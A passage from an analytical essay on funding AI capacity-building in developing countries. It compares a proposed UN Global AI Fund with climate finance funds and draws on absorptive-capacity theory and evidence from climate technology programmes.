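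The choice of a health model also changes the political argument for funding. Developing countries treat climate finance as a debt owed to them, while Guterres presents AI funding as "an investment in shared prosperity" that will open new markets. This argument is more likely to persuade donors and companies, but it gives a weaker claim to poor countries with few potential customers, which are the countries the fund is mainly meant to help.

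### The Oxford comparison of nine funds

Velasco and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, give the fullest treatment of the GCF as a precedent for AI. They first looked for features that recurred in funding for health, climate, infrastructure and technology. They then compared nine funds that differ in sector and mandate but all pay for public goods in poorer countries. They reason that a feature that helps in such different settings may also help with AI.

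Velasco and colleagues are mostly critical of the GCF. They credit it with following national climate strategies, but they find its decision-making centralised, its strategy rigid and its transparency insufficient. They add that late pledges have disrupted its funding cycles and that international organisations dominate its projects. These last two criticisms are consistent with the GCF's own figures. Another, "power asymmetry", is harder to assess, because their table lists the phrase without explaining it and the board's seats are divided equally between developed and developing countries.

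They also misstate the GCF's target as US$100 billion by 2030, and present it as an example of predictable funding. The Green Climate Fund's *Executive Director unveils “50 by 30” blueprint for reform* (2023) gives the figure as US$50 billion, and the Green Climate Fund (2024) later put it at "at least $50 billion". The larger number may come from a separate promise by developed countries to mobilise US$100 billion a year in climate finance from all sources. A target also does not make funding predictable, as the GCF's experience with donors shows.

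From the comparison they draw five principles for an AI fund:

- **Governance:** independent experts review proposals, and no contributor holds more than 20 per cent of the votes.
- **Predictable finance:** donors replenish the fund every three to five years, and it keeps a reserve that covers 12 months of spending.
- **Results:** a small set of indicators, which the fund revises as evidence comes in.
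- **Local ownership:** each country prepares its own investment case for data, algorithms and compute.
- **Integrity:** real-time financial reporting, random audits and protection for whistleblowers.

In practice, an approved country would get money for 12 months, and the fund would then review its progress before releasing more.

Most of this advice is sound, but the evidence for the governance principle is mixed. Velasco and colleagues present Gavi and the Global Fund as successes, yet their tables list "donor dominance" at the Global Fund and "power imbalances" at Gavi. The Adaptation Fund does better on balanced representation and national control, but they put its total funding at only US$923 million, against US$21 billion for Gavi. Fair governance is worth having for its own sake, but it does not seem to bring in money. Regular replenishments do not guarantee funding either. The United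 States cancelled its pledges to the GCF even though the fund already has a four-year cycle, which is within the range they recommend.

They call their findings hypotheses and acknowledge that no published research has systematically tested which ways of financing AI are effective in low-income countries. They also treat the idea that design may matter more than the amount of money as a hypothesis.

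They argue that pharmaceutical companies' seats on Gavi's board kept pricing data opaque, and they propose a 25 per cent cap on vendors in compute procurement. Guterres also wants to limit commercial influence over the fund. But he suggests a separate scheme in which companies supply discounted compute credits or training in return for access to new markets and a chance to recruit local talent. A ministry that builds its systems on one company's discounted credits may find it expensive to leave when they run out.

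### The objection to another UN body

During the GDC negotiations, developed countries resisted new UN mechanisms, including those that the advisory body had recommended. According to Narayanan, they objected most strongly to a new UN digital office, arguing that it might duplicate existing work, especially that of the International Telecommunication Union. The UN created the office anyway in January 2025 by converting the office of its technology envoy.

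Supporters of a fund reply that it would duplicate little. The advisory body found no global fund with the necessary scale and mandate. In its view, the UN's existing pooled funds, such as the Joint SDG Fund, have limited AI expertise, struggle to raise private money and do not always pay organisations outside the UN. Guterres adds that regional schemes leave gaps. Even if a proposed African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere could still go without support.

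These replies make a good case for new money but a weaker one for a new institution. Climate finance already has several funds with overlapping purposes, and Guterres himself cites the resulting fragmentation. His remedy is a platform where funders would share plans, look for joint projects and agree on how to measure results. Each funder would still decide what to fund, so the platform would have little more power over them than the Technology Executive Committee has over the Green Climate Fund.

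Adopting the UNCTAD and Guterres proposals separately also risks repeating the split between the CTCN and the GCF, where one body gives technical advice, another holds the money, and few projects pass between them. If governments want both, they should at least require the fund to consider the centre's finished studies under criteria that the two agree in advance.

### Where the proposal stands

Guterres renewed his call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). His target is now $3 billion, the top of his original range. He described this as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to United Nations in India. It is slightly less than the US$3.25 billion that the GCF's board approved in 2025, by Climate Funds Update's count.

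In the speech text printed by the Daily Tribune (2026), Guterres said that the General Assembly had encouraged him to call for a Global AI Fund. In the GDC, though, the Assembly had asked only for options. Narayanan and Danish still described the fund as "proposed" in May. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that Guterres would soon present recommendations for it.

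The UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador, proposed AI divides and capacity building as one of its themes. But their task was to summarize the discussion, and their summary cannot oblige anyone to contribute money. Secretary-General António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press for the AI fund. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

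Some money is available outside the UN process, though the largest figures are the least certain. In Kigali in April 2025, African leaders proposed a US$60 billion AI fund, but Guterres warned that several such announcements had not clearly said where the money would come from. Current AI, a partnership of governments, philanthropies and companies, started with US$400 million for open data sets and tools. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced US$7.5 million for a centre to expand the use of AI in health, farming and education. Microsoft plans to spend much more than either, with US$1.7 billion for Indonesia and US$1.3 billion for Mexico. But companies invest where they expect a return, and Guterres's tier 0 countries get almost none of this private money.

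## Why access to a technology is not enough to benefit from it

A government with enough money can buy computers, cloud services and training courses, but how much it benefits from them depends largely on what its people and institutions already know. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Where this capacity is weak, new equipment can sit idle or work only while foreign specialists stay to run it.

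### Absorptive capacity in firms and countries

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to learn from outsiders depends mostly on what it already knows about related subjects. They cite an experiment by Anderson, Farrell and Sauers in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. This was partly because the students who knew Pascal understood the concepts behind the commands.

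A firm can appoint one expert to follow outside developments and explain them to everyone else, but the others also need enough background to understand the explanation. Similarly, a ministry with one excellent AI adviser needs other staff who know enough to understand the advice.

Firms build much of this background through their own research, including research that never leads to a product. Cohen and Levinthal had put the idea into a mathematical model a year earlier, in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). In simple form it is:

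z = m + γ(θM + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains, m is its own research and M is its competitors' research. θ is the share of competitors' research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. γ is the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, from 0 to 1.

Suppose two firms each do 10 units of their own research, have access to 100 units of outside knowledge, and differ only in γ.

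| Share absorbed (γ) | Total with 100 units outside | Total with 200 units outside | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 | 50 |

With these illustrative numbers, the first firm would need access to 500 units of outside knowledge to gain as much as the second does from 100.

γ also depends on m, because doing research teaches staff to understand other people's. It is lower where outside knowledge is complex, poorly written down or not aimed at the firm's needs. A fast-moving field makes things worse, since keeping up takes more staff. Much of AI research fits this description.

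A firm that invests too little at the start can be shut out later, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". The firm knows too little to see why new developments matter, so it ignores them. If it does see why they matter, catching up costs more because it has less knowledge to build on.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of laboratory managers. If research helps firms learn, then how easy it is to learn should affect how much they spend on research, and the results supported this. The evidence is indirect, though, because they measured what firms spent, not how much knowledge any firm absorbed.

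This model applies to a country only by analogy. A country has no single research budget, and a bank in the capital may absorb AI easily while a rural clinic cannot. Economists had used the phrase "absorptive capacity" before Cohen and Levinthal, who were apparently the first to apply it to individual firms (Leahy and Neary, 2007).

In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel extend the argument to countries. In their model, a country can grow by inventing things or by copying the leaders. A country far behind has the advantage of having more to copy. But copying takes skilled workers, and the further behind a country is, the more of them it may need.

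Suppose one country has half the leaders' productivity and closes 2 per cent of the gap in a year, so its productivity grows by 2 per cent. A second country has a quarter of the leaders' productivity, so its gap is three times its own level. If it can close only 0.5 per cent of that gap, its productivity grows by 1.5 per cent and it falls further behind the first country, despite having more to copy.

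For a whole country, the nearest equivalent of γ is its national system of innovation. As the TEC describes it, this system includes research bodies, firms, rules, the organisations that finance and use technology, and the links between them all. A university may know how to adapt a solar pump to local wells, but farmers will gain little if no bank will lend them the money to buy one.

International programmes have generally found it easier to pay for workshops and foreign contacts than for research or lasting links between a country's own institutions. The cleaner production centres that two UN bodies began setting up in 1994 struggled to serve small companies because those companies had so little capacity of their own.

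### Evidence from climate technology

The Poznan programme, a forerunner of the Technology Mechanism, provides some evidence on what helps a technology become established. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) launched it in 2008 with US$50 million to help developing countries choose and try out climate technologies. UNFCCC's *Evaluation of the Poznan strategic programme on technology transfer* (2026) covers its work up to 2025.

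The evaluators used final project evaluations, other reports and interviews with staff from three organisations that had helped run the programme. They had limited access to people who had worked directly on the projects. The programme never had an overall framework for measuring its results, so the evaluators had to reconstruct one.

Eleven pilot projects received US$51.8 million from the GEF and US$228.9 million from other sources. The technologies had less potential to spread than planners had expected. Projects often cost more than planned, partly because supply chains were undeveloped and private finance was scarce.

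Pilots that focused on introducing a technology to a local market often produced quick results but led to little wider use. Those that worked on market conditions were slower, but the evaluators believe they did more to spread the technology. Projects that relied mostly on international consultants were expensive and left less knowledge behind. Pilots did best when they were part of an existing national strategy and had stable leadership. Putting a technology into use built more capacity than training alone.

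These findings fit the theory of absorptive capacity but do not separate the effect of that capacity from other factors. Expensive loans or a lack of suppliers can stop a technology from spreading even in a country with many good engineers.

The programme also paid for technology needs assessments, in which a country ranks the technologies it wants and plans how to introduce them. Two rounds, covering 36 and 26 countries, cost the GEF US$14.2 million. In a survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they had tried to use the results in other national work. Countries that understood climate finance were better at turning their plans into proposals a funder could accept.

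Countries got no structured help to carry out the plan after an assessment, so progress depended more on individual enthusiasts. Even so, the Green Climate Fund, the GEF and the Adaptation Fund have approved 34 projects that grew out of such assessments, with US$2.9 billion in funding and co-financing. That is much more than the assessments cost, but some of the projects might have gone ahead without them.

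The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) offers many more cases. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, it let developed countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. Project documents often described equipment or know-how that would come from abroad, although technology transfer was not an official aim.

*Analysis of technology transfer in CDM projects* (Seres, Haites and Murphy, 2009) examined 3,296 registered and proposed projects. About 36 per cent claimed to involve technology transfer. These accounted for 59 per cent of the annual emission cuts, so on average they cut about two and a half times as much as the others. Transfer was more common in projects with foreign participants.

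Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière (2008), in *The Clean Development Mechanism and the international diffusion of technologies*, found that technology transfer was 50 per cent more likely when a project took place in a subsidiary of a company from a developed country. A parent company can send its own engineers, so the equipment may work well while the host country learns little from it.

In China and Brazil, the share of new projects that claimed technology transfer fell significantly as the number of projects grew. Seres and colleagues explain that technology had spread beyond the first projects, so later ones had less need to import it. Murphy, Kirkman and colleagues (2015), in *Technology transfer in the CDM*, studied 3,949 projects registered by March 2012. They found that the rate of transfer fell in China, India and Brazil, which hosted most of the projects, but stayed high elsewhere.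 They expected at least 39 per cent of all the projects to involve transfer, and a follow-up survey suggested that the project documents were reasonably accurate.

China, India and Brazil already had large industries and many engineers, so, under the theory, they should have learned quickly. But they also had the most CDM projects and therefore the most practice. Countries with little industry attracted few projects, so the CDM provides the least evidence about the places where absorptive capacity is probably lowest.

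### What a country needs to use AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the UN, published a brief on capacity building in November 2026. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 with 40 experts from every region, according to UN News. The UN Innovation Network's summary of the brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports the panel's conclusion that access to AI does not in itself ensure that a country benefits. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had made a similar point about the panel's first report in July, saying in a United Nations statement that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

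Using AI requires reliable electricity and a steady internet connection. A country can rent computing power abroad to avoid the cost of a data centre, but its clinics and schools still need both. Billions of people live within range of mobile internet but do not use it. Some cannot afford a smartphone or data, some cannot read well, and others find little online in their own language. New phone masts will not solve these problems, and coverage figures overstate how many people can use AI because they leave these problems out.

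Data and languages affect how well AI works for people who have access to it. According to UNIN, AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little digital text, users can also get around safety protections more easily. A health ministry that tests a chatbot only in English could therefore approve a tool that gives most of its citizens worse and less safe advice. The ministry could find these problems by testing the chatbot on questions written with native speakers.

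Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel considers data, and the rules for managing it, the most reusable investment but currently the least funded. A good collection of recorded speech in a local language could serve a farming app this year and a court service later, and it would still be useful when today's models are out of date.

Skills are hard to measure, and UNIN notes that the number of people trained is only a partial measure. The Poznan pilots suggest one reason: people gained more from working with a technology than from training alone. The type of education also matters. Aghion and Jaravel describe research on American states in which research education did more for growth in states close to the technological frontier, while two-year colleges did more in states further behind. By analogy, a country that mainly adopts AI from abroad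 might gain more from several thousand competent technicians than from a few top researchers.

Trained people may also leave. In the same research, skilled workers moving to more advanced states accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the total effect. The figure may not apply to migration between countries, because moving between American states is easier than emigrating. But many poor countries also lose skilled workers this way.

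Institutions determine whether anyone acts on what an AI system produces. For example, a hospital that gets software to spot signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays also needs staff to check that the software works on local patients, and rules on who is responsible for errors. It also needs medicine for the people who turn out to be ill, because better detection changes little without it.

Governments also need expertise to buy well, because a ministry that cannot judge an AI product has to rely on the seller's word. It may not even know what expertise it lacks. Cohen and Levinthal described the same problem in firms, which need some absorptive capacity to recognize the value of having more.

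Evidence on AI is still limited. The panel draws on practical examples from different regions, including national training programmes, shared computing and locally developed language resources. These can help a government plan, but they cannot show whether skills, data, institutions or infrastructure matter most.

### How much access can do by itself

AI may need less preparation than many climate technologies. Anyone with a connected phone can ask a chatbot a question in ordinary language, without a local factory, computing centre or engineer. AI might even raise γ, the share of outside knowledge a user can absorb, because it can translate a manual, explain it at the reader's level and write a short program for someone who can't code. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for an extreme case in which anyone can absorb outside knowledge without special expertise, and AI comes fairly close to it for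 simple tasks. But a beginner is less likely to notice a wrong answer, and wrong answers are more common in languages AI handles badly.

Countries do not have to build leading models. They can use existing systems or adapt open models, and the panel says they can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented compute and well-chosen local data. This makes AI much more affordable for small countries, although many of them lack local data.

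UNIN reports that AI tools designed for specific tasks have already brought documented gains in health and farming. According to the Indian news site Onmanorama's summary of the panel's July report (Onmanorama, 2026), health workers in poorer areas use AI tools adapted to local languages to provide better care, and monitoring platforms track food security in more than 90 countries.

In these cases, somebody had already done much of the work of absorbing the technology. A nurse can use a tool in her own language because its developers understood both the language and her work. By contrast, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful only to people who know some biology, although more than 3 million researchers use its predictions.

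### Lack of capacity as an excuse

Developing countries have good reason to be wary of arguments about absorptive capacity. In the dispute over climate patents, developed countries said that a lack of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than patents. A donor can use the same argument to put off paying, and a company can use it to avoid sharing technology, so the recipient never gets the experience that would show it was ready.

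Deciding who lacks capacity is also partly political. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that questions about how states should build AI capacity, attract investment and develop talent are "fundamentally political", even when a scientific panel addresses them. If a donor insists that a country needs more training before it gets compute, the donor keeps control of the compute in the meantime.

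The organisation providing help may also have too few staff. The Poznan programme's regional centre for Africa, for example, received many more expressions of interest than its small staff could handle.

Low capacity doesn't justify delaying a country's access to a technology, because capacity grows through use. The firms Cohen and Levinthal studied learned to absorb outside knowledge by doing research themselves, and firms that wait too long can be locked out of later advances. The Poznan evaluators likewise found that learning by doing worked better than training alone. Countries with low capacity therefore need early access and plenty of practice.

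A government that only rents finished AI services may become good at using them without learning to adapt or replace them. The United Nations has warned that without deliberate capacity building, countries risk becoming merely consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it.

The model multiplies outside knowledge by γ, the share of it that a firm absorbs, so increasing either one adds more when the other is larger. For a firm that absorbs a tenth of 100 units, doubling either the outside knowledge or the share absorbed adds 10 units to its total, while doubling both adds 30.
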